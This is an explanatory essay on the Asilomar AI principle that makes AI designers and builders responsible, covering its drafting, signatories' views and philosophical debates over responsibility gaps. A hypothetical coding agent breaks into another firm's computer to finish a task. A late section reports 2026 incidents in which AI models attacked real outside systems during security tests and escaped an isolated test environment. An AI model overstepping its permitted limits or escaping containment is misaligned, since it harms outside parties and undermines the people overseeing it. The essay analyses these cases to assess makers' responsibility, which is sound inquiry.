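# Asilomar AI Principle 9: the moral responsibility of AI designers and builders

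## The principle, its origin and what its signatories said about it

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 statements about how people should research, build and use artificial intelligence. They came out of a conference that the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit, organized in January 2017 at Asilomar, on the California coast. The ninth principle, "Responsibility", describes designers and builders of advanced AI as "stakeholders in the moral implications of their use, misuse, and actions" and gives them "a responsibility and opportunity" to influence what those implications are (FLI, *Asilomar AI Principles*, 2017).

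The word "their" refers to the AI systems, so the makers' moral stake covers what customers do with a system as intended, what other people do with it against the makers' wishes, and what the system does by itself. The drafters did not define "advanced" or specify whether the designers and builders are individual engineers, the companies that employ them, or both.

FLI sorted the 23 principles into three groups: research issues (1 to 5), ethics and values (6 to 18) and longer-term issues (19 to 23). Principle 9 is in the second group. It follows Principle 8, on judicial transparency, under which an autonomous system that takes part in a court's decisions should provide an explanation that a competent human authority can audit. Under Principle 10, on value alignment, highly autonomous systems should have goals and behavior that reliably match human values. The order makes some sense, since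 Principles 7 and 8 are about finding out why a system did what it did, Principle 9 is about the builders, and Principle 10 is about what kind of system to build.

### How the conference arrived at the text

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies toward benefit and away from extreme, large-scale risks. It held its first AI conference in Puerto Rico in 2015, and the Asilomar conference was the sequel. FLI describes a five-day event, with a two-day workshop for researchers with FLI grants followed by a conference of two and a half days. The conference ran from 5 to 8 January 2017 and drew more than 100 people from AI research, economics, law, ethics and philosophy.

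According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organizers began drafting before the conference by reading existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiling a long list of views on how to manage the technology. They looked for overlaps and reduced the list to a set of principles. They then surveyed the people who were coming for suggestions and additions, and revised the draft heavily. At Asilomar, small breakout groups discussed the draft and produced several new principles, better versions of existing ones and, in some cases, rival versions of the same principle. The organizers then surveyed all the attendees on every version of every principle. Each of the 23 principles on the final list had the support of at least 90% of the participants.

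Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who attended and signed, thought the exercise was valuable because it consolidated earlier proposals. In *Patrick Lin Interview* (2017), one of a series Ariel Conn conducted for FLI, Lin called the list "something like a meta-analysis" of those proposals and mentioned that Stanford, the engineers' association IEEE and the White House had already put out their own. The idea in Principle 9 may well be older than the conference, though FLI's account does not trace any single principle to a particular report.

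The account also gives no separate vote figure for Principle 9 and does not indicate whether it was among the principles with rival versions. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, recalled in Conn's *Bart Selman Interview* (2017) that in lunchtime discussions most of the principles sounded reasonable and a few needed changes. The participants met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. Conn's *Roman Yampolskiy Interview* (2017) mentions the rule as a source of the meeting's open atmosphere. The rule also makes it hard for outsiders to reconstruct who argued for which wording.

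A 90% threshold is demanding, but it favors broadly worded principles. Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher who studies moral judgment, said in Conn's *Joshua Greene Interview* (2017) that the principles had to be general enough for agreement but specific enough that they were "not just completely empty". The vote is good evidence that the participants accepted the responsibility of AI's makers as a general proposition, but weak evidence that they agreed on what it would require of anyone in particular.

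FLI's account of the process needs some care as a historical source. It is dated 18 January 2017, ten days after the conference ended, yet it includes the remark that the principles "have since become one of the most influential sets of governance principles", so FLI must have revised the page later. The opening of the revised page also repeats a phrase from Principle 9. It describes a feeling, already present before the conference, that people involved in AI's development had "a responsibility and opportunity to shape it for the best".

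The phrase was in the original post, so FLI did not borrow it from the finished principle when it rewrote the page. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), which came out on 2 February, reprinted part of that post, in which the organizers described the meeting and wrote of "a huge responsibility and opportunity". Principle 9 uses the same key phrase more narrowly, for those who design and build AI, while the organizers were speaking of everyone with a part in the coming transition. Their aims in the same passage were modest for a text that assigns responsibility. They hoped that the principles would serve as material for discussion and as "aspirational goals".

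### Commentary on Principle 9

FLI seems never to have published an article about Principle 9. The Future of Life Institute's *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* lists an account of the drafting process and 13 articles on subjects such as privacy, income inequality and the danger of an arms race, but no title concerns Principle 9. Signatories and other commentators discussed the principle in a few answers in Conn's interviews, but these are their personal views, not an official FLI interpretation. In the Future of Life Institute's *Susan Craw Interview*, Conn explained that FLI wanted the series to get many people talking about how they read the principles, and that it regarded the text as "a starting point".

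Guruduth Banavar, a signatory who was then vice president of IBM Research, endorsed Principle 9 most warmly. "This one I particularly care about," he said in Conn's *Guruduth Banavar Interview* (2017). He held that AI researchers and developers, as a community, have a significant responsibility to think about human values, build them in and not compromise them, and that the community needed to take this more seriously. He also called the principle "a meta-level principle."

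Banavar did not explain the term, but the rest of the list suggests what he could have meant. Most of the principles describe a property that AI systems should have or an outcome that would be good. For example, systems should be safe, prosperity should be shared broadly, and people should be able to learn why a system caused harm. Few of the principles name anyone who has to bring this about. Under Principle 5, teams that develop AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, but that is a single task. Among the 13 principles on ethics and values, only Principle 9 names the makers of AI as the people who must act. On this reading, it is a principle about the other principles because it concerns who should carry them out. This fits Banavar's next remark, that "in all cases" the community should take more responsibility for incorporating the right principles into its work.

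The reading fits some principles better than others. Designers can do a great deal about safety, the transparency of failures and value alignment. They have far less power over whether all of humanity shares in the wealth that AI creates (Principle 15) or whether states avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons (Principle 18). If Principle 9 only requires designers and builders to carry out the other principles, it is also vague wherever they are.

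Greene asked what happens when nobody accepts responsibility for safety, a problem he called diffusion of responsibility. In his account, engineers hold that their job is to make the thing work, not to make sure that it hurts no one. Managers point to their quarterly targets and leave the question to lawmakers. Lawmakers hand it to a commission, which fills up with people from corporations whose interests may differ from the public's. "It's always someone else's job," Greene said. He considered it "not trivial" to give the responsibility to designers and builders, because then nobody involved in designing or building AI systems may treat safety as someone else's problem.

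Other answers from Greene also suggest that responsibility underlies several of the principles. He described Principle 16, on human control, as specifying what follows from the more general idea of responsibility, namely that a person either makes each decision or specifically delegates it to the machine. He connected Principle 1, which sets beneficial intelligence as the goal of research, with the idea that toolmakers should not be neutral about how people use their tools. Conn also recorded his explanation of why a list with no legal force might still matter. In 2017, he argued, nobody knew which company or country would end up with the most powerful AI, so nobody yet had a strong selfish reason to reject the norms, and expectations that people settle early are harder to abandon later. This argument weakens as the leading companies become known and have more to lose.

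John C. Havens, who directed an IEEE initiative on ethics in AI and autonomous systems, thought the phrase "designers and builders" was too narrow. In Conn's *John C. Havens Interview* (2017), he praised the phrase about stakeholders in moral implications but said he would have added the organizations or manufacturers behind the systems. He explained that engineers often receive a blueprint and an order to build it, under pressure to "make our quarterly numbers". They have a stake in the outcome but little control over it. Havens saw few options for an engineer with moral reservations besides blowing the whistle or quitting. He therefore wanted responsibility to fall on the whole organization, including shareholders.

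Conn raised the example of the Manhattan Project, where many workers did not know they were helping to build an atomic bomb. Havens replied that such secrecy shifts responsibility back to the manufacturer. He called it "a cop-out" for a company to plead its engineers' ignorance when it had chosen not to tell them what they were building.

Greene and Havens describe much the same workplace, including the quarterly figures, but draw different lessons from it. Greene worries that engineers will disown a responsibility they really have, while Havens worries that the text will assign engineers a responsibility that should fall on their employers. Both can be right about different people, and the wording allows for both concerns because a company, like a person, can be a designer and builder. Havens's amendment would have settled the matter in the text, but FLI's published version still has the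 original wording.

Susan Schneider, a philosopher and cognitive scientist then at the University of Connecticut, had no objection to the principle but doubted that people would live by it. In Conn's *Susan Schneider Interview* (2017), she said the difficulty is getting people to internalize such principles, look past their own interest and anticipate the social effects of their research. When Conn asked how one might implement them worldwide, including in uncooperative dictatorships, Schneider admitted that she had no idea. The version of Principle 9 in her interview ends with an "obligation and responsibility" to shape the moral implications, where FLI's official text has "responsibility and opportunity". Strictly speaking, she therefore agreed with a stronger claim than the one the conference adopted.

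Several other interviews do not cover Principle 9, including the one with Craw, the Future of Life Institute's *Kay Firth-Butterfield Interview* and Conn's *Stefano Ermon Interview* (2017). Lin and Selman did not discuss it by name either, but both argued that the people who build AI have responsibilities of their own.

### Signatures and the California resolutions

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the principles online as an open letter, which has 5,720 signatures. It had reached that total by June 2023, when a California resolution listed 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others. Principle 9 directly applies to many of the signatories. FLI's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) names Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and mentions research leaders at Google Brain, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI.

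However, signatories signed the whole list, so a signature does not show what someone thought of any one sentence. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed because he agreed with the spirit of the document. In the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview*, he said he was "a little bit torn" and had concerns about the wording of many principles.

California's legislature has taken up the list twice. Assemblyman Kevin Kiley introduced the first resolution, ACR 215, in April 2018. Open States' *ACR 215* (2018) records that the Assembly adopted it on 25 June and the Senate on 30 August by 39 votes to none. The Secretary of State filed it on 7 September as Resolution Chapter 206.

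The second resolution, ACR 96, followed in June 2023. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *ACR 96* (2023), calls it "virtually identical" to its predecessor and lists no registered supporters or opponents. The Assembly adopted it by 74 votes to none on 14 August 2023, and the record shows no vote against it at any stage. On 23 August the Senate sent it to its Judiciary Committee, where it stayed. CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023) gives its status as "Failed". AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) wrongly lists it as enacted on 30 November 2024. The resolution lapsed that day with the end of the two-year session, the date the California Legislative Counsel's *Glossary* gives for the end of regular sessions.

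Even the successful resolution created no legal duties for AI designers or builders. Both texts express the legislature's support for the 23 principles as "guiding values" for AI development and related public policy, and neither gives Principle 9 special weight. A concurrent resolution needs the approval of both houses but not the governor's signature, and California resolutions do not have the force of law, as Capitol Weekly's *Micheli Files* explains. FLI acknowledged this when it welcomed the 2018 vote, writing that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations".

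## Who is responsible, for what, and on what grounds

Principle 9 claims that designers and builders are "stakeholders" in the moral implications of their systems, and that they have a responsibility to shape those implications. The second claim is much stronger than the first and does not follow from it.

### From a stake to a responsibility

A stakeholder is normally someone with an interest in how a thing turns out. Merriam-Webster's definitions include anyone involved in or affected by a course of action. A person can be a stakeholder in this sense without having to answer for the result. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses the word just as broadly in its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which defines stakeholders as all organizations and individuals "involved in, or affected by, AI systems, directly or indirectly".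 That includes a patient injured by a faulty system. The OECD places accountability on a narrower group, "AI actors", who play an active part in a system's lifecycle.

The word "stakeholders" alone would put the makers of an AI system on a level with its victims, who also have a stake in what it does. The makers' obligation comes from the principle's ending, which gives them "a responsibility and opportunity to shape those implications". They have "a" responsibility, which leaves room for customers and lawmakers to have theirs. An opportunity is not itself a duty, but the obligation depends on it, since people can hardly have a duty to influence what they have no chance of influencing. The variant in Conn's interview with Schneider drops "opportunity" and so loses this condition. The phrase "to shape" makes the responsibility one for the future, because nobody can shape an injury that has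 already happened.

"Responsibility" has several meanings, and a fatal accident helps distinguish them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012, revised 2023) retells the case from the work of the computer ethicist Donald Gotterbarn. A programmer wrote software to move an X-ray device up or down a pole to whatever height a technician chose, but did not consider that a patient might be in the way. A technician later set the device to tabletop height, not realizing that a patient was still underneath, and it crushed the patient.

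Both the programmer and the technician were causally responsible, because each contributed to the death. Causal responsibility does not by itself imply praise or blame, since even a storm can be causally responsible for a flood. Moral responsibility concerns whether praise or blame is appropriate. Most accounts require that the person had some control over the outcome, could have known what might follow and was free to act differently. Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position, such as a technician's duty to check the table. Legal responsibility, or liability, concerns who broke the law and who must pay.

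An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* takes similar distinctions from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and warns that people often confuse responsibility with liability. Gotterbarn kept the two separate. He held that the programmer had a moral responsibility to think about where the patient might be, even if no law required it.

Principle 9 looks most like a statement of role responsibility, since it gives people a duty based on their work. But the role is loosely defined, and Lin told Conn that AI has no cohesive professional identity. Doctors, lawyers and architects have required training, licenses and codes of ethics, while anyone who can write code is effectively a programmer. New doctors can look up most of their duties, but new AI engineers in 2017 had much less guidance to consult, and Principle 9 does not specify their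 duties.

Who was at fault for the death in the X-ray case is a question of backward-looking responsibility. The programmer also had a forward-looking responsibility to consider beforehand what could go wrong. Gotterbarn thought that computing professionals focused too much on fault, an approach he called a malpractice model, and that this encouraged them to collect excuses. He wanted them to accept a "positive" responsibility to minimize foreseeable harm, whether or not anyone would later hold them to account.

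Principle 9 belongs with Gotterbarn's positive responsibility. Neglecting a forward-looking duty is a common reason for blame afterwards, but a builder who took every sensible precaution may have done its duty even though someone was hurt. A careless builder has failed in its duty even if, by luck, nobody was hurt. The principle contains nothing about blame, apology or compensation, so deriving them from it requires a further premise about what people owe when they neglect such a duty.

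### Which designers and builders

Even with Havens's amendment, the principle would not settle how much is required of an employee and how much of the company. The most natural guide is its word "opportunity". An employee who tests a system can report a fault, argue about it and refuse to sign off, but usually cannot delay the release, as the company can. If responsibility follows the opportunity to shape outcomes, the company has much more of it than the employee, but the employee still has some.

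It is harder to decide how responsible the maker of a single component is. Someone who publishes a free library for reading text files may never learn that an AI company has built it into a product. It would be odd to call that person a builder of "advanced AI systems". But a firm that supplies the language model inside another firm's product has also made a component, and that component determines most of what the product does. Responsibility therefore depends more on how much the maker knew about where the component would be used, and how much it controls the system's behavior, than on whether it is a component. The OECD text lists suppliers of "AI knowledge", a term that includes data, code and models, among those with whom AI actors should cooperate to manage risks.

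Principle 9 does not mention deployers, the companies or people who put a finished system to work. A hospital that buys an AI system and connects it to patient records makes choices that matter a great deal to patients. Unless connecting and configuring a system counts as building it, the hospital's responsibility must rest on something other than Principle 9.

### Use, misuse and actions

The principle covers three ways a system can cause harm, and the builder's position differs in each. For example, a company might sell a coding agent, a program that writes, tests and runs software on a customer's instructions.

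A hospital uses the agent to rewrite the program that calculates drug doses, a type of job the company advertises. The agent confuses two units of measurement, and patients receive the wrong doses. This is harm from use. The company could have predicted that an agent writing medical software would sometimes get a unit wrong, even though it could not have predicted this particular error. It could also have reduced the danger by testing the agent on medical work, warning hospitals about what it found, or declining to sell to them. The hospital had some control too, since it could have checked the program before relying on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the business ethicist Kirsten Martin argues that a company that chooses to sell a system into a particular setting takes on responsibility for its ethical implications there. On that view, the company's responsibility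 is clearest in this case.

Now suppose a criminal misuses the agent by telling it that he is checking his own bank's security, then using it to steal from other people's accounts. The company could foresee that somebody would try this, though not who or when. But makers can foresee misuse of almost anything if foreseeing only means being able to imagine it. Havens told Conn about an engineer who had to state on a form whether a robotic product could have a military purpose. The engineer felt obliged to answer yes and was frustrated, because the same is true of a shovel. The Stanford entry raises a similar question about whether phone manufacturers should have anticipated that people would use their products in roadside bombs.

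A more useful test would be based on how likely the misuse is, how bad it would be, how much the product adds to what a criminal could do anyway, and what the maker could do about it. The coding agent does worse than the shovel on most of these counts. A shovel maker has no influence after the sale, but a company that runs an agent on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. If the company instead lets customers download the agent and run it themselves, it loses most of that control on release and is then responsible mainly for the decision to release, though the thief is no less guilty in either case.

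In the last case nobody intends any harm. A customer asks the agent to make a slow program run faster. The agent finds a powerful computer that belongs to another firm, guesses the password and runs the program there. The break-in is one of the system's "actions". Greene illustrated the underlying problem to Conn with the example of a boss who tells an employee, "Go figure it out". A person would assume without being told that they must not break any laws or spend all the company's money, but a machine might not.

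The builder probably could not have foreseen the route the agent took, but could more plausibly have foreseen the general kind of event. Lack of foresight also becomes a weaker excuse as similar cases become known. The Stanford entry describes an early computer worm, a program that copies itself, which spread much faster than the programmer who released it had expected. Philosophers could reasonably debate at the time whether releasing it was negligent, but the entry points out that nobody would accept the excuse today. Once one agent has broken into a computer to finish a task, every other builder of agents has been warned. Builders also have some control in advance, through the permissions they give an agent and the means they provide to stop it.

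Lin suggested a stronger view of such cases. If a human driver swerves by reflex and hits someone, people see an accident. If a self-driving car makes the same swerve, he told Conn, it "seems to be a premeditated harm", because programmers scripted the decision or training had already determined it. This reasoning fits a rule that someone wrote down better than it fits learned behavior, because premeditation requires a person who considered the act, and training can determine what a system will do without anyone having considered it. People do, however, decide whether to release a system whose behavior they cannot predict. *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* makes the same point about a possible responsibility gap, a harm for which no person seems to meet the usual conditions for blame. It argues that if agents with no responsible human behind them ever go into use,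 that will be because humans chose to trust the learning algorithms and to do without ways of assigning responsibility.

### The argument for the principle

The interviews contain most of an argument for Principle 9. With one premise added about power over the design, it goes roughly like this:

1. Without the makers, the system and its effects would not exist.
2. Makers put values into a system when they design it.
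3. Makers often know about risks that nobody else can see.
4. Makers have the power to change the design.
5. Makers cannot hand the whole job to lawyers, ethicists or anyone else.

Therefore, makers have a responsibility to shape the moral implications of what they make.

Lin relied most on the causal premise. "If it weren't for them," he said of scientists and engineers, these products and effects "wouldn't have happened", and he concluded that their responsibility was moral as well as causal. The premise is usually true, but causation alone would make too many people responsible. The theft from the bank would not have happened without the electricity company, the firm that made the chips or the teacher who taught the programmer to code. Few people would say that the teacher has a responsibility to shape the moral implications of coding agents.

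In the philosopher Joel Feinberg's analysis of fault, summarized in the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a person is at fault for a harm if their act caused it, the act was faulty because it made harm inappropriately likely, and the harm was of the sort the act made likely. The chip firm meets only the causal condition. A company that sold the agent to hospitals without running its medical tests could meet all three if the doses turn out wrong. Skipping those tests would not put the company at fault if the same agent leaked the hospital's payroll, because a payroll leak is not the sort of harm that skipping them made likely.

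The causal premise can also be too narrow. An engineer at a large company may truthfully say that a colleague would have written the same code, and a company may say the same of its rivals. The product would then have existed without any one of them, and by Lin's test none of them is responsible. That seems wrong, so the argument needs something besides causation.

Lin's claim that technology carries values supplies part of the grounds for holding makers responsible. He gave the example of health apps from Silicon Valley that did not track periods because the men who programmed them had not thought of it. He admitted that the effect of design is usually subtler. The example counts against the idea that technology is neutral and shows that makers can build in values by oversight. If so, their responsibility has to include looking for what they have missed. Lin's claim is strongest for ordinary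 use and weaker for misuse, where people may turn a product to purposes its designers never imagined, although a designer who leaves out an obvious safeguard has also made a choice.

The argument from knowledge comes from a story Selman told Conn. At a data science conference, an undergraduate asked why a student should care about ethics if the responsibility would lie with an employer such as Google. The speaker answered that the person who writes the code is often the only one who knows exactly what is in it. He showed software for drive-by-wire cars, which are steered electronically, that was full of safety risks. Only the person building it knew about them, even though the employer might have the final legal or financial responsibility "in some abstract legal sense".

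This is a good reason for the engineer to speak up, and it may be a reason to do more, depending on what the engineer can change. The argument also assumes that someone understands the code, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes today's computer systems as generally incomprehensible to any single programmer. When a system learns from data, a person can know every line of the training program and still not know how the resulting system will behave. Makers usually still know more than outsiders because they have seen the tests and the failures, but that knowledge belongs to a team or a company more than to one programmer.

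The premise of power over the design best fits the principle's wording, because "opportunity" refers to that power. Martin combines it with knowledge, arguing that developers and the companies that sell their systems know about the design decisions and are in a unique position to build particular ideas and biases into the technology. Together, the two premises explain why the teacher and the electricity company are not responsible, and why a junior engineer is less responsible than a chief executive. They do not show that makers alone are responsible, because regulators and customers also have power, but that is not part of the principle.

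It is less clear whether "shape" includes deciding not to build. Lin quoted the astronomer Martin Rees, who wrote that scientists should forgo risky or unethical experiments. Refusing to build is the fullest use of a maker's power, and it may be the only one available to an employee without influence. But the principle's wording suggests people who are going ahead with a project and want it to go well, so a company could accept Principle 9 in full without ever asking whether its product should exist.

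Lin thought the engineers who leave ethics to the lawyers and ethicists were "right and wrong". A division of labor is efficient, but engineers cannot hand over everything, since an engineer who simply maximizes some benefit has already made an ethical choice before any lawyer sees the product. This argument shows that engineers keep some responsibility, but not how much, and a company with a good safety team could reasonably leave its engineers with less.

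### The Rules and the OECD principle

The idea that makers answer morally for their computer systems is older than the Asilomar conference. In March 2010 a workshop of philosophers, computer scientists, lawyers and practitioners began writing a short statement known as "The Rules" under the computer scientist Keith Miller. Miller (2011), in *Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts*, reported that 50 people had already helped to write it. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2012), in a paper with the same title, printed version 27, which has five rules.

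Under Rule 1, people who design, develop or deploy a computing artifact are morally responsible for it and for its "foreseeable effects", and they share this responsibility with others who do the same or who knowingly use the artifact. Under Rule 2, this shared responsibility "is not a zero-sum game", so one person's responsibility does not shrink simply because more people join the project. This answers the problem of many hands, the difficulty of finding anyone responsible when many people each contributed a little. Rule 3 makes users responsible for their use of the artifact. Rule 4 calls for a reasonable effort to take account of the artifact's social and technical setting, and Rule 5 forbids deceiving users about the artifact.

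The Rules demand more than Principle 9 by making people "answerable" under Rule 2 for an artifact's behavior and effects after deployment, so their responsibility is backward-looking as well as forward-looking. But each person is answerable only for what they could reasonably have foreseen. Principle 9 has no such limit, perhaps because it only asks people to help shape a technology's implications, which makes it easier to give them a share in all of them. A foreseeability limit could also let people reduce their responsibility by not looking very hard for possible effects. Rule 4 partly addresses this, since someone who makes no effort to understand the artifact's setting has already acted irresponsibly.

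The Rules also assign responsibility to users, which Principle 9 does not. Grodzinsky and colleagues thought that anyone planning to use an artifact for an unintended purpose should first ask its creator for advice. This is sensible in the hospital's case but useless in the thief's. They also noted the irony that most software developers disclaim all warranties, even when customers use the software exactly as intended.

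The OECD adopted its principles in May 2019 and revised them in 2023 and 2024. They are not legally binding, but governments that adhere to them make a political commitment. Under Principle 1.5, AI actors should be accountable for the proper functioning of their systems according to their roles, the context and the state of the art. They should also manage risks throughout a system's life in line with their "ability to act". The principle covers organizations and individuals, including deployers, and so answers Havens's complaint about engineers with little control. The 2024 revision added safeguards against intentional and unintentional misuse, and mechanisms to override, repair or shut down systems that behave in undesired ways.

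According to the OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, "responsibility" can refer to a causal link between an actor and an outcome, "liability" to adverse legal consequences, and "accountability" to an expectation that guides conduct and allows people to explain their decisions. The OECD preferred "accountability" because AI actors should be able to demonstrate what they did, for example by documenting key decisions or allowing audits. For the coding agent, that could mean keeping a record of the medical tests and of who decided that the results were good enough. Principle 9 would give the company a reason to run the tests, but it does not require that record.

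## Objections: unpredictable systems, shared work and no enforcement

The case for Principle 9 depends heavily on how much makers know about their systems and how much they can change them. Both seem to decrease when a system keeps learning after release.

### Unpredictable systems

Philosophers still discuss the argument in Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). It starts from the two usual conditions for moral responsibility, which are knowledge and the freedom to act differently. Matthias treated them together as control.

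The operating manual for an ordinary machine determines who has control. It describes what the machine will do in normal use, and an operator who relies on the manual takes over responsibility from the manufacturer. Matthias applied this even to candles. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because no user expects that.

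A learning machine upsets this arrangement by changing its own rules while it works. Matthias imagined an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but cannot predict how long a particular passenger will wait on a given day. The manufacturer also cannot remove all mistakes, because the system learns by trial and error. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to be responsible for them. Society could avoid this responsibility gap by giving up such machines, but he thought that unrealistic because simpler programs cannot handle tasks such as traffic control and medical diagnosis.

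Matt Scherer, a lawyer who studies AI, had a similar intuition. Discussing autonomous weapons in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Law and Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), he told Conn that it would seem "almost unfair" to hold the original manufacturer of an autonomous system responsible for what the system learned outside its creator's control. But Scherer was describing blame after the event. Principle 9 is much closer to an argument he had made earlier in the conversation, that the law moves too slowly to manage the risks of self-driving cars, so their designers would need to be proactive in making sure the cars benefited buyers and the public.

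Matthias's argument also concentrates on the moment when the machine acts and mentions the earlier decision to release it only in a footnote. There he allowed that the elevator company might be responsible for selling such elevators if it had not properly advertised the dangers. He called this "a different point" and added that there might have been no safe alternative to sell. But the point bears directly on a principle about makers, because much of what makers do is decide what to sell and what to warn people about.

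Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, developed the reply with the example of an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle that she can neither control nor predict. She makes no effort to anticipate or reduce the risks, and the vehicle injures bystanders. The vehicle's unpredictability does not excuse her, because it gave her a reason to take more care. Königs inferred that a responsibility gap can arise only where nobody was careless or malicious. He did not rule out such cases, but he challenged those who believe in them to specify a kind of conduct that would be blameless with an autonomous machine but blameworthy with a conventional one.

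Matthias's elevator may be an example. If a conventional elevator left a passenger waiting for half an hour, people would look for a programming error and blame whoever made the error, whereas a careful maker of a learning elevator may have made no error. But a careful maker of conventional elevators can also miss an obscure fault, and most people would call the result an accident. Matthias accepted that some accidents are nobody's fault, such as the loss of a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm. With learning systems, such accidents could become a normal part of how a product works, which seems to be new.

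Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects the assumption that technology creates a responsibility gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and "active", or forward-looking, responsibility. They classify Matthias's problem as a gap in culpability. This distinction matters for Principle 9 because a gap in culpability would not show that there is a gap in active responsibility. Makers may have more reason to take precautions if nobody will be to blame for failures.

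Part of the dispute is about what "responsible" means. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2025), trace it to older disagreements among philosophers, including one over the importance of reactions such as resentment. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), asks who must answer for a harm, rather than who is to blame. He borrows a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams in which a truck driver, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. The driver would be callous to call this bad luck and move on. Kiener thinks the driver owes the parents an explanation, an assurance that he took care and perhaps an apology, because he caused a kind of harm that drivers have an obligation to guard against.

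Makers of AI could be answerable in the same way without having done anything wrong. Kiener admits that most philosophers do not recognize this as genuine moral responsibility, and a critic could object that he is now discussing a different concept. But Matthias's own definition of responsibility included being able to explain one's intentions and beliefs when asked. A maker who cannot explain a system's decision can still explain why they released the system and what precautions they took.

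Champagne's *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025) disputes a different part of Königs's view, that responsibility gaps might exist without being much of a problem. Champagne thinks this makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. The injured bystanders would probably also see the gap as a problem, though they may mind the lack of a culprit less than the lack of anyone who will put things right.

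### The security-test incidents of 2026

Some recent cases help test both sides. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, disclosed that three of its models had broken into the real systems of outside organizations during security tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), each model's exercise was to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said that the exercise was a simulation with no internet access. In fact the internet was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that had built the tests, and neither company had noticed.

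In September Anthropic published a longer assessment and added a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. In the case that worried the company most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise and attacked it.

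Anthropic had considerable control over the conditions. It commissioned the tests, wrote the instructions and ran the models without the safeguards it puts on released products, as is standard in such tests. Its July report listed precautions that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, such as checking every route to the internet beforehand, which the people running the tests had not done, and watching the logs during the tests. The instructions could also have specified which systems were off limits. None of these steps required anyone to predict what a model would do.

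The models' conduct is harder to judge. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which arguably had reason to believe that everything was simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models had been reckless in pursuing their task and had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that the systems were real. Its pre-release checks had not predicted misconduct this severe. Anthropic had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted limits. It also could not find a single root cause in the models' training.

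This partly supports Matthias. A company that cannot explain its model's behavior even after an investigation lacks the control he attributed to a traditional programmer. But the company had seen and publicly reported milder versions of both faults in earlier models, so it could have foreseen the general kind of conduct, even if not its severity or how it would come about.

Anthropic also chose between two versions of Mythos 5, one of which had practiced on tasks that rewarded the model for accepting a legitimate obstacle instead of getting around it. The version without this practice did slightly worse on the company's alignment tests, though within the usual variation, and employees found it much more usable. People at Anthropic chose that version with some evidence that it might behave worse. The company now calls leaving out the training a mistake made on imperfect information, and thinks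 the omission probably contributed to the model's behavior.

By Königs's test, the incidents are poor examples of a responsibility gap, because the makers and testers left out precautions they could have taken. Scherer's remark does not apply either, because the models learned their behavior during Anthropic's own training rather than while a distant customer was using them. However, almost all the evidence comes from Anthropic. The company agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, which would have access to its staff and records.

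An incident at OpenAI supports Matthias's argument better. Nine days before Anthropic's disclosure, OpenAI reported that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A tester can't check for a flaw that nobody knows about, but can prepare for one by monitoring what leaves the environment and being ready to shut it down.

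### Many hands

Even when people made all the relevant choices, it may be difficult to say who made them. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, described this problem in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). People normally blame someone for a harm only if that person both caused it and was at fault. Large organizations build computer systems, often out of components that other organizations wrote earlier, so causation and fault may be spread across people who never met. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the mid-1980s. Software errors contributed, as did poor testing, missing hardware safeguards and error messages that operators could not interpret.

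Nissenbaum regarded the problem of many hands as one of several barriers to accountability, not as proof that nobody was responsible, and wanted clearer standards of care to help remove those barriers. Another barrier was the habit of blaming the computer, an excuse that some laws now rule out for AI. Königs sets the problem of many hands aside because Nissenbaum's argument does not depend on learning machines. In practice, unpredictability and the problem of many hands make each other worse. When nobody can tell why a system failed, it is hard to tell whose contribution mattered.

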